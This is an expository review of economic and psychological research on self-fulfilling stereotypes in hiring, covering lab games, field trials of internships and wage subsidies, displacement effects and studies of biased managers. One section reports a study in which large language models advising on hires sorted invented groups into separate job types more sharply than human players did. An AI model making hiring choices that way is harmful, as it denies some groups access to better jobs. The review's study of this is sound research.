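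Dianat and colleagues attribute this to firms' beliefs changing more slowly than their hiring. The working-paper version, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), reports those beliefs for the 12 sessions. In the ordinary version, firms put the chance that a purple worker would invest at 49% before the subsidy, 58% during it and 51% afterwards. A firm needs this chance to be 67% to hire without a subsidy, but only 50% with the ordinary one. The subsidy therefore changed firms' hiring without convincing them that hiring would be worthwhile without it. With the large subsidy, the figures were 51%, 60% and 49%. With the long one, they were 66%, 87% and 83%, so beliefs ended well above the 67% needed to hire without a subsidy.

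Firms do not seem to have developed a dislike of purple workers during the game. A dislike might show in hiring choices that did not fit a firm's stated beliefs, but the firms that made such choices hired purple workers at least as often as green ones.

Sticky beliefs are probably only part of the explanation. During the ordinary subsidy, 65% of purple workers invested, slightly below the 67% that unsubsidised firms require, so even a firm with accurate beliefs would have stopped hiring them when the payments ended. The large subsidy raised the figure only to 69%, even though purple workers could have worked out that firms would nearly always hire them. Under the long subsidy, 88% invested.

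The information on the screen may also have slowed learning. The displayed averages included every round since the first, when purple workers had good reason not to invest. After the ordinary subsidy, the displayed investment rate for purple workers would have been about 41%, although 65% had invested in the latest stage. Participants' beliefs about purple workers were more optimistic than these averages. But a real intervention would probably work faster if employers could see the results of recent cohorts separately from those of older cohorts.

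### How much did the longer subsidy help?

Dianat and colleagues conclude that a subsidy needs to be both substantial and long-lasting, but the evidence for a long subsidy has some weaknesses. The gap between the hiring rates of green and purple workers shrank from 20 percentage points before the long subsidy to 8 after it because firms hired fewer green workers. They hired 63% of purple workers both before and after.

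The sessions with the long subsidy also started from a better position, with 75% of purple workers investing before any subsidy, compared with 50% in the sessions with the ordinary subsidy. Across the 12 sessions, the long subsidy raised the hiring of purple workers by 31 points in its first ten rounds, compared with 17 points for the ordinary one. Dianat and colleagues suggest that participants responded to knowing that the subsidy would last. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the better start.

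In their working paper, Dianat and colleagues left three sessions out of the analysis of the subsidies, one with the large subsidy and two with the long one, because the hiring gap in the second stage of those sessions was not significant at the 1% level. They reasoned that a study of how to reverse discrimination should focus on sessions where discrimination had taken hold. The published analysis includes all 15 sessions, and they report that dropping the three does not change their qualitative conclusions.

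Comparing the two versions shows that after the subsidy ended, firms in the three excluded sessions hired only about 37% of green workers and about 53% of purple ones. Without these sessions, firms hired 76% of purple workers after the long subsidy instead of 63%, but the remaining gap between the groups was 18 points instead of 8. With or without these sessions, the two shorter subsidies had no lasting benefit.

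### Quotas with computerised employers

Kidd and colleagues tested Coate and Loury's quota directly in an experiment where participants played workers and a computer played the firms. They easily reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium, in which a quota ends the stereotype, but participants' behaviour diverged from the predicted patronising equilibrium, in which the stereotype persists.

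Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, used a similar design but later removed the quota. Ninety students at Deakin University in Melbourne played members of the disadvantaged group. In each round they learned their cost of investing, a random number from 0 to 100, and decided whether to invest. The good job was worth 100 points more than the ordinary one. As in the example with three test results, they could pass, fail or get an unclear result. They played ten rounds without a quota, fifteen with one and ten after its removal, plus practice rounds. The instructions did not mention discrimination or quotas, so participants noticed only that their chances of getting the good job had changed.

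The three versions of the game differed in what theory predicted. The table gives the predicted and actual share of participants who invested.

| Predicted / actual investment | Before the quota | Under the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10% / 45% | 40% / 51% | 40% / 48% |
| Patronising | 10% / 41% | 20% / 36% | 10% / 31% |
| Worsening | 40% / 59% | 20% / 46% | 40% / 48% |

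Participants invested more than the theory predicted in every phase of every version. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that people may be too optimistic, or may work harder simply because they know someone is watching or because something has changed. If real workers also over-invest, a group could reach the level at which employers relax their standard even where theory predicts a lasting stereotype.

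The quota's effect is hard to establish because investment tended to fall during each phase and every session had the same order of phases. Feltovich and colleagues estimated what would have happened if each phase had continued. By these estimates, the quota raised investment in the benign and patronising versions and made no significant difference in the worsening one. Removing it raised investment lastingly only in the worsening version.

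In a simpler comparison of the phases' averages that also adjusts for each person's costs, however, the quota had no significant effect in the first two versions and lowered investment in the third, as Coate and Loury's model predicts. A control group that played the same number of rounds without a quota would have helped to decide between these interpretations.

### Why ending a policy can raise or lower investment

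Dianat and colleagues found that purple workers invested less once the subsidy ended, with the share who invested falling from 65% to 48% in the ordinary version. In the worsening version of the quota game, the share rose from 46% to 48%, and Feltovich and colleagues estimated that ending the quota had a larger effect than this 2-point rise. The two games reward investment differently.

In the quota game, as in Coate and Loury's model, investing helps a worker only by improving the chance of getting the good job. Before the quota in the worsening version, workers had a 40% chance of the good job if they invested and no chance if they did not, so investing was worth 40 points. When the quota began, the computer accepted two thirds of the workers who failed the test. Workers who invested were now certain to get the job, but those who did not had a 73% chance, so investing was worth only 27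 points. The incentive to invest rose again when the quota ended.

In Dianat and colleagues' game, investing does not affect the chance of being hired, because firms cannot see any sign of it. It does affect what the worker earns in the job. If p is the chance that the firm hires, the worker's gain from investing is

600p − 400

The gain from investing is −400 tokens for a worker who will certainly not get the job and 200 for one who certainly will. A subsidy that makes hiring more likely therefore increases the incentive to invest, and ending the subsidy reduces it.

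Real jobs combine both kinds of reward. Where pay is fixed and employers can rarely dismiss anyone, easier entry probably has the effect Coate and Loury feared. Where earnings depend on performance, as in commission sales, it may encourage preparation. An internship followed by free hiring is probably closer to the second case. To predict the effect of easier entry, a policymaker therefore needs to know how much more a well-prepared person gains than a badly prepared one after getting in.

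### Two workers and one job

In Dianat and colleagues' experiment, each firm met one worker at a time, so workers did not compete for jobs. A modest difference in beliefs matters much more when only one person can get the job. In the working paper, Dianat and colleagues used firms' stated beliefs to estimate whom they would have chosen between a green worker and a purple one. After the subsidy ended, 7% of firms would have chosen the purple worker in the ordinary version, 3% in the large version and 25% in the long version.

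de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, tested the effect of competition itself. Their 144 participants at the University of Amsterdam played 50 rounds in groups of four employers, four green workers and four purple workers. Unlike Dianat and colleagues, they never gave either colour higher costs. A worker who invested sent a high signal 75% of the time, and one who did not invest sent a high signal 25% of the time. In one version, each employer met a single worker. In the other, each employer met one worker of each colour and could hire only one of them.

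Without competition, the rates at which employers hired workers with a high signal differed by only 3 percentage points between the colours, even though de Haan and colleagues defined the disadvantaged colour afterwards as the one hired less. With competition, the gap was 26 points. When both workers sent a high signal, it was 41 points over the whole session and 50 points in the second half. Each colour ended up ahead in half of the twelve groups, so the colours themselves did not cause the gap.

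An employer who considers one worker at a time can hire good candidates of both colours, so a small difference between the colours' past performance does not matter. When two good candidates compete for one job, an employer who cares only about profit always chooses the one whose colour has the slightly better record. Workers of the other colour then have less reason to invest, and their record gets worse. In four of the six groups with competition, the colour that initially invested a little less was at a disadvantage by about the tenth round and remained so.

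In theory, workers of the disadvantaged colour should have stopped investing altogether, but about half still invested in the second half of the session. De Haan and colleagues classed ten of the 24 employers in the competitive version as colour-blind because they did not consistently choose the favoured colour when both workers had high signals. These employers earned about 10% less in such rounds than they could have. The others still hired the disadvantaged worker if that worker alone had a high signal, so they discriminated only when candidates looked equally good.

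A minority of colour-blind employers can therefore keep a group investing even if it cannot close the gap, provided the minority is large enough. In de Haan and colleagues' model, if fewer than about 18% of employers are colour-blind, the rest do best in a discriminatory equilibrium by ignoring the disadvantaged colour entirely. Its members then invest so rarely that even a high signal does not convince these employers.

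A rule for choosing between equally good candidates would act directly on this kind of discrimination. An employer could draw lots or favour the disadvantaged group, which British law allows when candidates are equally qualified. De Haan and colleagues recommend the game for comparing affirmative action programmes, but they did not test such a rule. They also warn that discrimination can raise total earnings when jobs are scarce, because it settles who should pay for an education, but they still regard the resulting injustice as a reason for governments to consider affirmative action.

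### Employers who stop exploring

The games so far concern self-fulfilling beliefs, while psychologists have studied learning traps, in which employers never test their low opinion of a group. Earlier research attributed false stereotypes to people's motives, limited mental capacity or lack of information. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) offers another explanation, that sensible individual choices lead people to explore too little.

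A later hiring game by Bai and others shows how this can happen. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes and reuses the game. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on filling jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player picks one applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a bonus for successes. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

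Human players tended to repeat choices that had worked. After a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, for example, they kept choosing Tufas for similar jobs. They ended up assigning different groups to different kinds of work, and afterwards rated some groups as more competent or caring than others.

A simple rule can produce much of this pattern. Suppose a player keeps choosing the same group for one kind of job until a hire fails, and ten of the 40 rounds involve that kind of job. There is a 39% chance that the first nine hires all succeed, in which case the player gives all ten jobs to one group. The player loses nothing, since any other choice would have succeeded equally often, but some groups never get the better jobs. In Komiyama and Noda's model, by contrast, firms that underrate a group miss better candidates.

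Wu and colleagues measured this sorting with a stratification index, which is 0 if each group gets an equal mix of the four kinds of job and 2 if each group gets only one kind. Random hiring scores about 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only a few jobs. Human players scored 0.84.

### The same game played by language models

Wu and colleagues then had large language models play the game 30 times for each model and style of prompt. The leading models scored 1.39 on average, sorting the groups more sharply than people did. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79. The lowest score among the leading models was 0.89, for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B when prompted to reason step by step. Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku.

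The models were probably not repeating stereotypes from their training data, because the groups' names were invented and the jobs each group ended up in varied about as much between runs as between human players. Removing known biases about race or sex from a model would therefore not prevent this kind of bias. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend across generations is more informative than any single score.

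Wu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Asking a model to reason step by step before choosing usually lowered the score a little, but often not significantly.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models they tested. It lowered Qwen's score, but only to 0.91.
- Cutting the success rate from 90% to 10% reduced sorting, because failures gave the models a reason to try other groups. The size of the effect varied. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned step by step and 1.23 when it did not.
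- Adding diversity to the goal in the prompt was the most effective and reliable remedy.

The models had been told to maximise successful hires, and favouring one group did not conflict with that goal. Telling them to value diversity gave them a reason to explore. Komiyama and Noda's subsidy gives firms a similar reason by paying them to try candidates they know little about. An instruction in a prompt is much cheaper than a subsidy, but an employer has to choose to include it, and it may reduce successful hires where applicants really do differ.

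### What the games leave out

Feltovich and colleagues argue that over-investment does not undermine their conclusions about real labour markets, because they study changes in investment rather than its level. This argument holds only if people over-invest to the same extent under each policy. In their data, investment in the benign version exceeded the prediction by 35 points before the quota, 11 points during it and 8 points after it. Part of the apparent effect of a policy may therefore be a change in how much people over-invest.

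The experiments also have few independent observations. Participants in the same session influence each other, so 268 people in 15 sessions provide much less evidence than 268 separate people would. Dianat and colleagues had five sessions for each subsidy, and de Haan and colleagues had six groups for each version. One or two groups that settle into an unusual pattern can change the averages considerably, as happened in the three sessions that the working paper left out.

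In Dianat and colleagues' and de Haan and colleagues' games, employers learned after each round whether a worker had invested, even if they had rejected that worker. This feedback rules out learning traps, but real employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done. The game with four invented groups allows learning traps because only hires produce evidence, but its applicants never decide whether to prepare. A real employer may have to learn only from hires while applicants decide whether to prepare, and neither kind of game shows how these two problems interact.

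Laboratory employers also have no history with the groups they judge, so they do not start out disliking purple workers, and purple workers do not arrive expecting unfair treatment. Dianat and colleagues suspect that dislike would make the gaps worse. But a real employer who works alongside someone for a year learns far more than whether that person invested, and this might change beliefs that ten rounds of a game did not.

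The timescale is another difficulty. The same people play the disadvantaged workers throughout, so those deciding whether to invest after a subsidy remember when investing went unrewarded. In a real labour market, a lasting measure could work through younger people who never had that experience. The difference between ten and twenty rounds also does not correspond to any number of years.

None of these games includes a hiring pipeline. Firms in Dianat and colleagues' experiment receive the subsidy for the hire itself, and no participant goes through an internship before a second employer freely decides whether to hire them. A direct test of Hu and Chen's proposal would need at least two hiring stages, with a representation rule at the first, and a new cohort of workers who could see how the previous one had fared.

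## Randomised trials of internships, training and trial hires

Unlike the laboratory games, field trials have a real first stage, followed by a real labour market in which employers choose freely. Most follow the workers, so they can show that an early opportunity helps the person who gets it. Hardly any follow the employers to see whether they later hire more people from the same group without being paid to.

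### A first job with a public rating

Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested a very simple trial hire on oDesk, a website where mostly American employers hired remote workers around the world. In 2010 she advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, whose output had no value to her, and 3,767 people applied asking for $3 an hour or less. She offered the job to 952 of them, chosen at random, and gave those who did it a public rating from one to five, as the site required of every employer.

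Among applicants who had never had a job on the site, 12% of those Pallais did not choose to hire found a job in the next two months, compared with 30% of those she hired and rated with the usual short, polite comment. Being hired and rated raised their average earnings from $10 to $27. Over the whole sample, a job from Pallais added about $20 to a worker's earnings after two months and about $66 after six, and each hire cost her less than $17.

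The ratings seem to have made the difference, since ten hours of typing is too little to teach anyone much. While the chosen workers were still doing her task, other employers could see that they had been hired but not how well they were doing, and the workers got no more outside jobs than the control group. In the week after their ratings appeared, they got significantly more.

Pallais gave half of the chosen workers a more detailed comment if they scored at least four. The comment stated, for example, whether they had met the deadline. For workers who already had a record on the site, an ordinary rating had no effect, but eligibility for the detailed comment raised the share with a later job from 53% to 69%. Disclosing that a worker had met the deadline raised earnings over two months by $24, while disclosing a missed deadline lowered them by $35.

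Pallais argues that firms hire too few novices because the worker, not the firm, benefits from a good rating. In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms neglect an underrated group for a similar reason. But Pallais's ratings gave employers information about individual workers, and her experiment does not test whether employers became more willing to hire other novices without ratings. Her model suggests they would become less willing. When more workers have proved their ability, wages fall and total employment rises, but the minimum expected ability needed to be hired also rises, so some untested novices are no longer hired.

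### Short jobs and internships

Offline trials mostly find effects in the same direction, though less precisely. Beam and Quimbo (2023), in *The Impact of Short-Term Employment for Low-Income Youth*, studied short-term work experience for disadvantaged young people in the Philippines who were still at school. Eight to twelve months later, it had raised their employment rate by 4.4 percentage points, from roughly 6% to 10%. They think it mainly signalled qualities that employers could not otherwise see.

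Godlonton (2018), in *Employment Exposure*, randomly varied young men's chances of getting a short-term job in urban Malawi. The job experience raised wages substantially over the following eight months, while the estimated effect on employment was positive but imprecise. The returns were largest among men who had done badly on a literacy and numeracy test. This may be because a work record matters most to people whose other signals are poor, in which case short jobs would be especially useful to a group that has had worse schools. Another possible reason is that the job taught skills, and the men with low scores had more to learn.

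In a 2014 trial in Yemen, the country's Small and Micro Enterprise Promotion Service paid half the cost of internships of up to six months for recent graduates in Sanaa and Aden. It held a lottery among applicants whose fields of study matched the posts firms wanted to fill, assigning 430 people to the treatment group and 153 to the control group. Firms interviewed the candidates and chose whom to take, so only 158 of the 430 became interns.

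Graduates in the control group worked for an average of 3.9 months in 2014, and an internship added another 3.4 months. The internships resembled ordinary jobs. Three quarters of the interns said they spent at least two hours a day on tasks they considered beneath them, and employed graduates in the control group said much the same.

Evidence on outcomes after the internships is thin because civil war forced the cancellation of the programme's second year and the later surveys. A hurried telephone survey in March 2015, as war approached, reached 79% of the sample and covered the period up to five months after the internships. The treatment group scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index combining several measures of employment, but almost none of the individual measures differed significantly.

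Women in the control group were less likely to work than men and earned less. The internships appear to have helped men more than women, although with only 160 women in the sample the difference could easily be chance. Women and men in the treatment group were about equally likely to get an internship, but equal access to this first stage did not visibly narrow the gap between the sexes, and the programme may have widened it.

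### Skills that a worker can prove

*Tackling Youth Unemployment* (Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways to train young people in Uganda. The trial recruited applicants for vocational scholarships from the charity BRAC and assigned them by lottery to a vocational course, an apprenticeship in a firm or a control group (summary by the same team for Microeconomic Insights). Both kinds of training lasted six months. The paper reports that the trial tracked 1,700 workers and 1,500 firms over four years, in a setting where more than 60% of young people were unemployed. According to the paper's supplement, the trial had lost only 13% of the workers by the final survey.

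Averaged over the three years after training, apprentices and vocational trainees had gained similar skills in their trades, and both were more likely to be employed than the control group. Alfonsi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the vocational courses were the better policy. They fitted a model of how workers move between jobs and unemployment, and estimated that vocational trainees got more job offers when they were out of work, probably because the courses led to certificates. A firm that trains an apprentice learns how good the apprentice is, but if the apprentice has to leave, the next employer knows little about their ability.

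As in Pallais's trial, a large part of the benefit came from evidence that other employers could see. This matters for Hu and Chen's proposal, which relies on permanent employers judging workers by their records. An internship that leaves no record outside the host firm would help interns only if the host kept them. The Ugandan trial provides little evidence on the theory of training subsidies, in which employers relax their standard once enough members of a group have prepared. It compared trained and untrained young people, and employers had no reason to change their view of young Ugandans in general.

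### When the subsidy ends

*Soft Skills or Hard Cash?*, a working paper by Groh, Krishnan and colleagues, describes a trial that aimed to overcome employers' reluctance to hire young women in Jordan. Only 23% of female community college graduates there had a job 16 months after graduating, although 93% had said they wanted to work. In surveys, employers said young women were less committed to their careers and less flexible about hours.

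The sample was 1,350 women, nearly all of one year's graduates from eight public colleges. One group got a voucher that paid an employer the minimum wage, about $210 a month, for up to six months. A second was invited to a 45-hour course in skills such as teamwork, business writing and interviews. A third was offered both, and the fourth was a control group.

The course had no effect on employment on average. In *Do Wage Subsidies Provide a Stepping-Stone to Employment for Recent College Graduates?*, Groh, Krishnan and colleagues (2016) estimate that the voucher raised employment by 38 percentage points in the short run. Four months after the voucher period ended, the average effect was much smaller and no longer significant, and in and around the capital, Amman, there was no effect left. Groh and colleagues had also asked academics and development professionals to predict the results. Almost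 all underestimated the short-run effect, and on the whole they expected more of it to last.

Groh and colleagues blame the minimum wage for how little of the effect lasted, since firms had to start paying it themselves when the voucher ran out. A firm that paid the minimum had been getting the graduate's work free, so it had a reason to hire her even if it thought her work was worth far less than her wage. Some firms may have learned that it was worth more, but evidently not many. In the laboratory, Dianat and colleagues' largest subsidy left no lasting benefit either.

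Trials in other countries have had different results. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports on a wage voucher for young South Africans. Groh and colleagues summarise a trial in Argentina. David McKenzie, who worked on the Jordanian trial, reviews more recent trials in the World Bank's *Updating my priors on the effectiveness of wage subsidies in developing countries*.

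| Country | Subsidy | Gain in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | To the employer, the full minimum wage for up to six months | 38 points during the voucher period, not significant four months after it |
| South Africa | To the employer, for six months | 7 points after one year, and the gain outlasted the voucher |
| Argentina | To the employer, part of the wage | 6 points after 18 months, mostly in informal or temporary jobs |
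| Mexico | To the worker, about 17% of a formal wage for six months | 4 points in formal jobs after one year and after two |
| North Macedonia | To the employer, half the wage for a year, plus an interview for the worker | 14 points in formal jobs after three and a half years |

Subsidies look better in the table than in the results from Jordan, but the lasting gains are hard to credit to employers' learning. McKenzie notes that very few firms in South Africa and Argentina hired anyone with a voucher, and employers cannot learn from vouchers that go unused. Perhaps holding a voucher made young people look for work more persistently or confidently.

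The Mexican subsidy went directly to 970 young people who had finished secondary school, on condition that they took a formal job. The researchers argue that these young people had underestimated how fast formal wages rise with experience, and so had held out for higher starting pay than they could get. If so, they were in a learning trap like the one Komiyama and Noda describe, except that workers rather than employers held the mistaken belief. They had not tested it because they had never taken formal jobs, and the subsidy paid them to try one.

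*Can subsidized employment tackle long-term unemployment?* (2025) reports a trial in North Macedonia with only 153 long-term unemployed people and 22 vacancies, in which a lottery decided who got an interview for a subsidised job. According to McKenzie, the gain seems to have gone to those who were then offered the job, and an interview alone did little. If this holds more widely, a shortlist rule that produces interviews without offers would do little for the extra candidates.

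### Measuring displacement

Outside Amman, the Jordanian voucher still seemed to raise employment by 8.5 percentage points at the last survey, but Groh and colleagues doubt that it created jobs. The sample contained nearly every new graduate of the colleges, and those in small towns were competing for the same few posts. Voucher holders may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to graduates in the control group. Each such job would count twice in the comparison, as a gain for the voucher group and a loss for the control group.

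An ordinary trial cannot detect whether the people it helps displace other job seekers, because its control group is in the same market. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used two lotteries to measure displacement in a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers to find work. The first lottery set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets (none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all). The second determined which individuals received the offer.

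The invented figures below illustrate this with the share of eligible job seekers who find a stable job in three otherwise similar towns.

| | Nobody offered help | Half offered help | Everybody offered help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those offered help | – | 24% | 21% |
| Those not offered help | 20% | 17% | – |
| All eligible job seekers | 20% | 20.5% | 21% |

A trial run only in the middle town would find a gain of 7 points. Compared with the first town, which shows what would have happened without the programme, those who got help gained 4 points and those who did not lost 3. Overall, the programme added one job for every 200 job seekers. The third town shows that a full-scale programme would achieve a gain of 1 point.

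Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those not assigned. But the gain did not last, and part of it came from jobs that would otherwise have gone to eligible job seekers who were left out. This displacement was worst in weak labour markets and where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

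Pallais reached a more favourable conclusion about her own market, though by a weaker method. She compared oDesk's 74 job categories, some of which her workers entered in large numbers and others hardly at all. After the experiment, employment grew faster in the categories that more of her workers had entered. She estimates that total work on the site rose by 950 hours a week, while her workers did 1,010 extra hours, so they took little work from others. However, pay in the affected categories fell by about $0.22 an hour on average, so people already working there probably lost something. Her workers were not randomly assigned to categories, so the result depends on her assumption that the categories would otherwise have followed their earlier trends.

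Both results may be right. Help with job hunting moves a person up the queue without giving employers new information, whereas a rating lets employers find good workers they would have passed over, and some may then hire more people. oDesk also had very low hiring costs and employers all over the world, so it could probably absorb extra workers more easily than a French town.

A programme's effect on the gap between groups also depends on who misses out on jobs because of it. Suppose a programme gets jobs for 10 members of group B, and 8 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other people. If those 8 people are all from group A, the gap narrows by 18 jobs, although the programme created only 2. If they are all from group B, the gap narrows by 2. In France, the people who missed out were young, educated job seekers like the participants. A programme for group B could easily displace other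 members of group B if it operated in a segregated trade or in a district where most applicants come from that group. To distinguish these cases, a trial would need Crépon and colleagues' two lotteries and separate results for each group.

### Do employers go on hiring from the group?

Few trials have tested whether employers hire more people from a disadvantaged group after the help ends. The trials above measure whether individual participants have jobs later, and none was designed to test whether a racial or caste gap closes. *Wage Subsidies to Promote Female Hiring* (Bussolo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a trial in Pakistan, where about a quarter of women and 80% of men have paid work.

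The researchers recruited 1,227 firms that were advertising a vacancy on the country's largest job site without asking for a man or a woman. They offered 657 of the firms the chance of a six-month wage subsidy if they hired a woman for the post. Each firm first named the smallest subsidy it would accept. A computer then drew an amount at random, and the firm was offered that amount only if it was at least the firm's minimum. Because a firm's answer affected whether it got an offer but not the amount, it had no reason to exaggerate. Firms asked for 15% of the salary on average, compared with 26% when the same question had been hypothetical.

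Among the control firms, 43% hired a woman. The treatment raised this share by 10.7 percentage points, and by much more in firms that had no female employees. It did not change the share of women among applicants or, as far as the data show, among interviewees, so the firms seem to have chosen differently from similar shortlists. McKenzie points out that the treatment changed who got the job without creating an extra one.

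Of the 439 firms offered the subsidy, 247 hired a woman. Bussolo and colleagues' estimates imply that only about 70 to 90 of these jobs would otherwise have gone to a man or stayed empty. Nearly half of those 247 firms never completed the paperwork to claim the subsidy.

Their evidence on later behaviour comes from three places:

- One month after the payments ended, they reached 112 of the 131 women whose employers had claimed the subsidy. About 72% were still with the same firm, and none of those who had left gave the end of the subsidy as the reason.
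- They compared about 25,000 job advertisements that the firms posted between 2020 and 2024. Before the trial, 14% asked for a man. Afterwards this share fell by about 3 points among treated firms and rose by about 2 among control firms.
- Some 18 months after the trial began, treated firms were 13 points more likely to have a woman in the advertised post. The share of women among all staff had not changed, and neither had their share among people hired in the previous six months.

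The best evidence that any effect carried over to unsubsidised hiring comes from firms' advertisements for other vacancies. Firms that had been all male changed most, becoming 8 percentage points less likely to ask for a man and 7 points more likely to ask for a woman. But the advertisements don't show whom the firms hired. A firm that hoped for another subsidy would also have had a reason to stop asking for men, if it knew that only gender-neutral advertisements had qualified.

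The lack of change among all staff is weak evidence that employers did not change their minds. Half of the firms had more than 16 employees, and one extra woman in every eight or so firms of that size would raise the female share by less than a percentage point. The figure for recent hires is more relevant, because a change of mind should appear there. But the last survey reached only 27% of the firms, as many had closed, moved or refused to take part, so it could have missed an effect large enough to matter.

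Each Pakistani firm got a subsidy for one hire, and it would not be surprising if one hire changed little. In the earlier trial-hire example, a firm still had a 41% chance of wrongly giving up on a group after ten hires. Bussolo and colleagues think the subsidy made managers less uncertain about how women would perform, which fits the larger effect in all-male firms. They accept that it may instead have covered the one-off costs of taking on a first woman, or compensated managers who disliked hiring one, and they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

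The contrast with Jordan suggests that the effects of a small subsidy may last longer than those of a large one. A firm that accepts a 15% subsidy still pays 85% of the salary, so it will hire only someone it thinks is nearly worth the full salary, and it has little reason to let her go when the subsidy ends. A voucher for the whole minimum wage attracts firms that don't intend to keep anyone. But the two trials also differed in other ways. The Pakistani firms already had a vacancy, and they had not asked for a man.

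Employers can sometimes learn from a subsidised hire. In a Nigerian trial that McKenzie worked on, about 200 small firms got a nine-month subsidy, which shrank over time, to hire a marketing or accounting worker through an agency. Nearly all of the firms hired someone, and a year after the subsidy ended, between 37% and 48% of the workers were still there. The firms were also more likely to use the agency again with their own money. However, they had learned the value of a kind of skill, and the trial did not study any particular group of workers.

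Employers who already think well of a group have less to discover about it. Shibuya and Tirmazee (2024), in *Understanding the costs of hiring women in Pakistan*, surveyed garment employers and found that 74% thought women at least as good as men at production jobs. Most of the factories still employed few women on the factory floor. The employers were more concerned about costs, particularly the cost of providing safe transport. A temporary subsidy could pay for separate toilets, which last, but a factory has to pay for transport every month.

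## Observed workplaces and policies that were withdrawn

In most trials, researchers stop tracking employers soon after the payments end. Company records and government returns cover employers for years, so researchers can use them to study how managers react to the people they hire and what firms do after a rule lapses. But employers' choices in these records aren't random, so researchers have to find variation that is close to random, such as a shift rota or the year in which a contract ended.

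### Managers who depress the performance they expect

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied new cashiers at 34 stores of a French grocery chain. The cashiers had six-month, government-subsidised contracts that served as a kind of trial hire, and the chain offered 30–40% of them a longer contract afterwards. A computer set their shifts to fit expected demand and the preferences of senior staff. The new cashiers could not choose their managers, so it was largely chance whether the manager on a given shift was biased.

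French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so a specialist organisation classified the cashiers by name. About 28% had names of North African or Sub-Saharan African origin. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how much longer people take to sort words when words describing a good employee share a side of the screen with North African names rather than French ones. By this measure, two thirds of the managers had a moderate to severe bias.

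Glover and colleagues then compared each cashier's performance under different managers. They tested whether it changed more for minority cashiers than for others, because a manager who was simply bad at the job would affect everyone. The table shows the effect of a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher.

| | Average for all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
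| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 points |
| Minutes worked beyond the schedule | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Articles scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

Over all shifts, minority cashiers performed about as well as the others. On days with unbiased managers, they served 9% more customers. That figure comes from only 301 cashier-days because few managers were unbiased.

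Biased managers seem more likely to have affected minority cashiers' performance through neglect than through harsh treatment. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember a biased manager, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more articles a minute under managers they remembered. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them, and said that these managers gave them less cleaning to do, usually the least popular task. Only half of the former cashiers answered the survey, so the evidence on the cause is weaker than the evidence on performance.

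Glover and colleagues think the results fit statistical discrimination in hiring. The chain pays everyone the same, so if it expects less output from minority cashiers, it will set a higher bar for minority applicants. Those it hires are more able than their colleagues, but biased supervision lowers their performance to the same level. The low expectation fulfills itself by reducing effort on the job. The study cannot test Coate and Loury's mechanism, in which people prepare less beforehand, because a cashier has the same skills on every shift.

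The study has other limitations. Cashiers may have saved their effort for days with managers they preferred, in which case they would not be more able than their colleagues. The managers took the bias test an average of 17 months after the shifts, and people's scores vary a good deal from one occasion to the next, so the measured effects are probably too small. Glover and colleagues also had no data on who got a second contract.

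The findings complicate the case for trial hires, because a trial's results depend partly on the supervisor. If a representation rule brought in equally able minority cashiers, biased managers would make them look worse, and the employer might take this as proof that its old standard was right. Hu and Chen's proposal has the same weakness, because permanent employers in their model judge workers by records that earlier managers helped shape.

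### A manager's first hires

Managers in the French stores rarely took part in hiring. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) studied managers who did, using a large US retailer's records from 2009 to 2016. Department managers there chose their own staff from shortlists that the personnel office drew up from a common pool, so applicants did not choose their manager. The sample was 7,615 managers who started hiring in those years and the 138,000 Black and white workers they hired.

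Benson and Lepage counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or was fired within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed for a year. Bad experiences were almost as common with white hires (19%) as with Black ones (21%). But if a manager's first Black hires left early, the Black share of the manager's hires was about 14% lower over the next three rounds of hiring and 5% lower over the three after that. Bad early experiences with white hires had no clear effect, and good early experiences with either group had little effect.

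Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences alone reduced later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year at this one company. The estimate is imprecise, and when they repeated the calculation on resampled data, nearly a tenth of the results showed no reduction.

After a bad experience, a manager's next Black hires were about 6 percentage points less likely to leave early, compared with an average of 22%, probably because the manager had raised the standard for Black applicants. This is evidence against prior prejudice as the explanation, since managers who drove Black staff away should have had repeated bad experiences. Benson and Lepage cannot tell whether a bad experience changed managers' beliefs or their feelings, and they count both as effects of experience.

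*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) shows why bad experiences can have more lasting effects than good ones when employers learn about a group only by hiring from it. Results from an experimental labour market supported the main predictions of Lepage's model.

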